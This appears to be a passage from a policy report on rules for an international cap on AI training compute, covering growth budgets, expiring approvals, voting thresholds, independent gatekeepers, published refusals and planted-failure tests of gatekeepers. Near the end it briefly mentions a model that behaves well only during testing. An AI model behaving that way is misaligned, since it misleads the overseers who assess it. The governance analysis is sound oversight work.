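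For *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (2012), Cooper and Edgett surveyed 211 businesses and found that gate meetings did not produce decisions in about half of them. Among the best performers, 85% had written criteria for continuing or stopping, compared with about a quarter of the worst. This is a correlation, and the businesses rated their own results. Cooper and Edgett also ran the institute that owns the Stage-Gate trademark. But written criteria take little effort to produce, and without them it is hard to show that a gatekeeper has lowered the standard.

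Faster development may weaken gates further. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from PDMA, an association of product developers, argues that gates should aim for fast learning rather than the best investment decisions, because AI lets firms build and test prototypes in days. That may suit a firm that can withdraw a bad product, but it would be a poor rule for a model that might do irreversible harm.

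### A growth budget

A growth budget limits how far the cap can rise over a rolling period, however many gates the developers pass. It is aimed at steps that get larger or come sooner. Suppose a treaty allows at most a 4× increase in any 24 months. If L(t) is the cap in month *t*, then

L(t) ≤ 4 × L(t − 24)

Successive steps multiply, so under a 4× limit for the whole period, a 2.5× step leaves room for only another 1.6×. Anyone who requests a larger step therefore has less room for growth in the rest of the period.

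The table applies this budget to the example in which the parties moved from yearly doublings to 2.5× every six months. The cap starts at 1.

| Month | Step the parties agreed | Cap without a budget | Cap with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2× | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2× | 4 | 4 |
| 24 | 2× | 8 | 4 |
| 30 | 2.5× | 20 | 4 |
| 36 | 2.5× | 50 | 8 |

With the budget, the cap after three years is 8, as originally planned, even though the parties agreed to speed up twice. They could take one step early, but then had to wait until month 36 for the next.

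The budget's two-year period must roll forward continuously. If it restarted every second January, the parties could raise the cap 4× in December and 4× again a few weeks later, for a total of 16×. The treaty would also need a maximum step size, because the budget alone would allow a single 4× jump.

The 4× budget is strict compared with the recent trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at 5× a year, or 25× in 24 months. But the budget does not account for better algorithms, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates make training about 3× more efficient each year. That is 9× over 24 months, so a 4× rise in the cap would have the effect of a 36× rise. To hold the combined growth to 4×, the parties would have to cut the cap by more than half.

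The cap would also do little to slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations, estimated how many would have been possible under caps of different sizes, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. A budget written in effective compute would cover more of the growth, but the parties would then also have to bargain over how much each new algorithm was worth.

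There is little direct evidence that governments keep to such budgets. The closest case is the yearly limit on increases in the blue whiting catch, which applies to the recommended total but not to each government's own quota. A budget also delays well-supported steps, not just bad ones, and developers may come to feel entitled to the full 4×.

### Approvals that lapse

Under most rules, a higher cap stays in force until someone wins the argument for lowering it. The parties could reverse this by making every approval lapse after, say, 12 months. The cap would then return to its previous level unless the gatekeeper renewed the approval on fresh evidence. This would work against the ratchet because inaction would lower the cap. A lapse would prevent new training runs at the higher level, but the parties would also have to decide whether developers could keep using models they had already trained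 at that level.

Legislators have long used expiry dates, called sunset clauses. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) illustrates the problem these clauses address with an Oxford oath against a man named Henry Symeonis, which began in 1264 and lasted until people had forgotten the reason for it. Texas reviews state agencies and abolishes them unless lawmakers renew them. The Texas Comptroller reports that the legislature enacts about 80% of the recommendations from these reviews, compared with about 20% of bills overall. The deadline seems to make lawmakers act, although the reviewers may also recommend changes they expect to pass.

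Sunset clauses do end some laws and public bodies. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied from Israel's parliament had expired. The Wyoming Liberty Group, which favours sunset reviews, cites a finding that American state commissions ended 21% of the statutes and boards they reviewed. That is about twice the share of capital plans that the Federal Reserve refused from 2013 to 2016. But Bar-Siman-Tov found little support for the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation.

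The effect of sunset laws may also wear off. In Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the economist Ryan Quandt summarises his research with Tanner Jones on roughly 60 years of state data. They associate sunset laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years, which is hard to believe, and the estimate shrinks when they compare only well-matched states. The gains taper off after about five years, which they attribute to the first reviews removing the weakest agencies and the rest learning how to survive review. AI developers could learn to get renewals in the same way.

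A compute agreement would be safer if each permission expired and the underlying limit stayed in force. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* finds that sunset provisions reduce the amount of state regulation more than other kinds of review do. A compute cap is a regulation, so an expiry date on the cap would loosen it by default. Finke gives the example of New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. The two countries extended it shortly before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now ended.

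Expiry dates can still help get an agreement signed. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, note earlier research suggesting that statutes with sunset provisions are more likely to pass. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a permanent cap that nobody signs and a temporary one that might lapse.

Automatic renewal is the simplest way around an approval that expires. A developer could also wait until the last week and argue that there is no time for a proper review. Texas lawmakers sometimes have to act in a special session to keep an agency from expiring, and a gatekeeper would be under more pressure than they are if a lapse would leave several data centres idle. The rule could require the developer to apply six months before expiry and allow only one short emergency extension.

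### A larger majority to raise the limit than to lower it

Governments designed the Montreal Protocol to get stricter. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) scheduled a 50% cut in CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise, so countries that used just over a third of the chemicals could keep the others from cancelling it. To adopt further adjustments, countries needed a two-thirds vote representing only half of consumption, according to the text of the 1990 amendment held by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

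The parties then tightened the schedule twice in five years. The dates below for developed countries come from *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a US government history, and from *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*.

| Agreed in | Cut in CFCs for developed countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 50% by the late 1990s |
| 1990 | 75% by 1998 and 100% by 2000 |
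| 1992 | 100% by 1996 |

The current text of UNEP's *Article 2* bases adjustments on regular assessments. Proposals must be circulated six months before the meeting, and the parties must try for consensus before voting. If they vote, an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The result binds every party, so a government cannot exempt itself as the whaling nations did. Any country may also adopt stricter rules.

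The voting rule was probably not the main reason the treaty was tightened. Scientists confirmed the link between CFCs and ozone loss soon after governments signed. The first modest limits also created a market for substitutes, and many businesses complied at no cost or even made money, so some of the affected companies benefited from tighter limits. With training compute, most of the financial incentives favor raising the limit, and there is no obvious substitute to sell.

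A compute treaty could require four of five council members to raise the cap but only three to lower it. If each member independently had a 60% chance of supporting an increase, it would pass 68% of the time under a simple majority but only 34% of the time under the four-vote rule. But if all five members faced the same competitive pressure and voted together, the four-vote rule would make no difference.

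The Executive Council in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with only the United States and China. With two members, the rule would require both to agree before raising the cap but let either lower it alone. Each government could then stop the other's largest projects at any time, which neither is likely to accept.

The rule can also discourage sensible cuts. A government that would support a temporary cut may vote against it if raising the cap again would take a larger majority. One answer is to let a simple majority lower the cap for six months, after which the cut would end unless members confirmed it.

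Governments that can't win the vote could try to change what the limit counts. If three members can decide that a certain kind of training no longer counts toward the limit, the four-vote rule is easy to get around. Any change that allows more training should therefore need the larger majority, whatever the parties call it.

### A gatekeeper with no stake in the next step

An independent gatekeeper mainly protects against pressure to approve the next step. To be independent in practice, the gatekeeper would need a fixed budget that didn't depend on the number of approvals, terms of office lasting several steps, and a ban on working for developers for some years afterwards. It would also need the power to refuse. ICES scientists hold no fishing quotas, but EU ministers set catch limits above their advice for years because it wasn't binding.

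Proposals for outside assessors can look better tested than they are. In the scenario Gan uses, development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and third-party assessors with a legal limit on risk reduce this to about 40%. The AI Futures Project chose both figures by judgement for a worked example, and Gan fitted his model to them. The model assumes this reduction, so its results aren't evidence that assessors would achieve it.

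An independent gatekeeper may still lack the knowledge to judge well. In Cooper and Edgett's survey, only 37% of businesses said their gatekeepers, who were managers inside the firm, generally made high-quality contributions. Outsiders would start with less information and depend more on what the developer chose to show them. They would need access to the model and its test records, and the right to question staff in private.

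A developer could also look for a lenient assessor or lobby for cuts to the regulator's budget. Assigning assessors at random would prevent the first, but lobbying is harder to prevent, as NASA showed when it moved much of its short-lived independent technical authority back into the field centres.

### Review against the original standard

Normalization of deviance works through a series of small steps, each compared only with the one before it. Suppose a gatekeeper accepts any model that misbehaves at most 10% more often than the last approved one. After seven steps, the rate could nearly double without any model failing. A periodic review would compare the latest model with the original standard and measure the total increase the gatekeeper had accepted since.

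Cooper recommends something similar for products. He warns against continuing a project merely because it is on schedule and within budget. In his example, managers regularly plot a project's expected value per day of remaining work against the forecast they made when they approved it. After about seven months, the value falls below the forecast because early customers are unenthusiastic and some tasks are taking longer than planned. The managers immediately call a meeting to decide whether to stop. Cooper also wants team leaders to raise a red flag when something goes wrong, without waiting for the next gate.

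Washington State applies the idea to government programmes. The *Guide to sunset reviews* from JLARC, the legislature's auditors, lists questions including whether a programme complies with what lawmakers intended. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, explain that state reviewers can recommend ending a law or board, changing it or leaving it alone. A review of a compute cap should allow the same outcomes, since the original standard may have been wrong.

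The review should require the gatekeeper to justify the whole departure from the first standard at once, but it shouldn't automatically restore that standard, which may have been too strict. Biologists' 1976 rules for recombinant DNA probably were. A review in 1981 would have found a large departure from them, but NIH could have cited evidence to justify most of it for ordinary work with *E. coli* K-12. NASA could not have cited such evidence for accepting O-ring erosion.

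For AI, the gatekeeper would have to keep the original tests, thresholds and reasons, and give them about every two years to reviewers who took no part in the approvals. The main weakness is that tests become outdated, because developers may train models on them and new models may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for at the start. Reviewers can still use the original reasons. For example, if the first standard required that people be able to monitor a model's reasoning, reviewers can ask whether people still can, even if the old test no longer measures it.

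### Publishing refusals, delays and withdrawn requests

When a gatekeeper publishes only its approvals, outsiders can't tell whether it is strict. Suppose developers make 20 requests. The gatekeeper approves 14 and refuses one, and the developers withdraw the other five after bad test results. The gatekeeper refused only 7% of the requests it decided, but 30% of all requests were not approved.

Withdrawn requests matter because repeated attempts can get a dangerous model through. If the model has a 20% chance of passing a test each time, and the attempts are independent, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Someone who sees only the successful attempt will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

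Developers should have to register a request before testing begins. The gatekeeper would later publish whether the request was approved, refused, delayed or withdrawn, with a short reason and the first and last results. The Fed published both sets of results for banks that revised their plans. The gatekeeper could leave out details that would help an attacker.

Inside companies, Cooper has each gatekeeper score a project separately, then shows all the scores on a screen so that everyone can see the disagreements before the group decides. A body that approves training compute could likewise publish its members' scores. People could then tell a narrow approval from a unanimous one and see whether the same member kept objecting to the same problem.

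Developers could avoid the register by asking the gatekeeper privately whether they would pass and applying only if the answer was yes. Requiring a public log of such meetings would help, though it wouldn't catch every conversation. Publicity may also make gatekeepers less willing to refuse. One who has seen Boeing's shares fall on news of a delay may prefer to give a private warning. Publication can't stop a developer by itself. It gives other people the information they need to object, but someone with power has to listen to them.

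### Planted failures

Under this rule, an outside team gives the gatekeeper cases the team knows are defective and counts how many the gatekeeper approves. Airport security agencies do this when they send staff through checkpoints with fake weapons. This is the only rule here that directly measures how often the gatekeeper approves defective cases, which makes a long run of passes easier to interpret.

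The outside team could alter the test records for a real model, or train a small model to have a hidden but harmless fault. It would mix these cases with sound ones, because a gatekeeper could catch every planted failure just by refusing everything. The gatekeeper would have to commit to a decision on each case before learning whether it contained a planted failure.

Even a few dozen planted failures would be informative. If the gatekeeper catches 10 out of 10, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. If it catches 29 out of 29, the bound falls below 10%. A scheme with two real gates a year would need almost 15 years to produce 29 cases, and nobody would know which of the real models had been dangerous.

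If the gatekeeper misses three out of ten, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 7%, from the 20% assumed earlier. The treaty could set a maximum miss rate and freeze the cap whenever the gatekeeper exceeds it.

Regular practice at refusing may also help. Cooper blames weak gates on managers who don't know how to say no. University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4*, citing a survey of 105 business units, similarly describes companies whose gates are little more than project reviews. Having to refuse several planted cases a year would at least teach gatekeepers how to do it.

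The bounds apply only to faults like the planted ones. A team that wants the gatekeeper to look good can choose easy faults, and no team can plant a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. The gatekeeper may also recognise planted cases because the paperwork looks different or someone warned them. The team should therefore report to a body other than the gatekeeper. A good score would still be weak evidence about the danger of a model that behaves well only during testing.

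### When a rule is too rigid to last

The main objection to these rules is that governments may abandon a limit they can't adjust. Japan left the naval treaties when it could not get equal terms, and the whaling commission lost members during its arguments over quotas. Giving a treaty no end date doesn't prevent this. Finke notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002 after deciding it needed missile defences. If governments can leave easily, the choice may be between a limit that loosens a little too fast and no limit.

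Slow steps may also favour developers outside the agreement. The 4× budget allows the cap to double each year. If an outsider starts with a tenth of the permitted compute and grows 5× a year, it reaches the cap in about two and a half years. If the members halted completely, it would catch up sooner, in about 17 months. But if the members could hold the outsider to 2.5× a year, it would take more than ten years to reach the doubling cap. Control over the supply of chips therefore matters more than the exact size of the steps.

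In Gan's model, the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. In his calibration, a rival that starts six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, while a rival with equal compute needs 4.4. If the rival keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay on using new models for research both lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall chance of one. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up to a very capable model. Requiring the leader to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers spreads the delay more evenly. These results slightly favour a growth budget, which also spreads its delay over many years, but Gan's figures are illustrative.

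Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so that factories wouldn't move there, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. They also gave developing countries more time to comply and created a fund to help them. Members of a compute treaty could similarly refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders and offer those who joined access to computing for permitted uses. These measures would work less well against a country that could make its own chips.

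The ozone treaty also suggests that governments will stay in a strict agreement if they expect regular chances to revise it. Megumi Seki of the treaty's secretariat told Mongabay that the treaty proceeded step by step rather than "cold-turkey", with periodic assessments of the science, technology and economics. But the treaty was easier to keep than a compute cap would be, because compliance got cheaper as substitutes improved. A developer that wants larger models gives up more under a cap as its stock of chips grows.

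The objection is weakest against planted failures, publication and review against the original standard. These rules don't limit how far the cap can rise, so they wouldn't delay a well-supported step for long, and a government that wanted a higher cap would have little reason to leave the treaty over them. They mostly take staff time and cause some embarrassment. They also help if the cap has to rise quickly, because they show how much the gatekeeper knew when it approved the increase.

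An independent gatekeeper should survive within one country, where a law can protect it. It is more fragile between rival states, since governments may not accept a refusal from a body they don't control. Governments could instead keep the final decision but be required to publish their reasons whenever they overrule the gatekeeper. This would be weaker than a veto but harder to ignore than private advice.

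Letting approvals lapse and requiring larger majorities carry more risk, because a lapse can impose a sudden loss on a government and a larger majority requirement can leave it facing a permanent veto. Less computing capacity would stand idle if each lapse lowered the cap by only one small step. For the majority rule, Finke suggests naming a subset of countries whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. This prevents one small member from blocking everyone but makes it easier for the largest countries to loosen the cap together.

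The growth budget is the most vulnerable of these rules because it can block an increase that everyone has good reason to support. An escape clause would make it more durable, as long as it didn't work like the naval escalator clause, which could only loosen the limits. The clause could let a large majority of the parties vote to exceed the budget once, then require slower growth later to make up the difference. If they raised the cap 6.25× in one 24-month period, they could raise it only 2.56× in the next, which would keep the four-year total at 16×. The parties would be tempted to cancel that lower limit when it took effect, so cancelling it should require at least as large a majority as the original exception.
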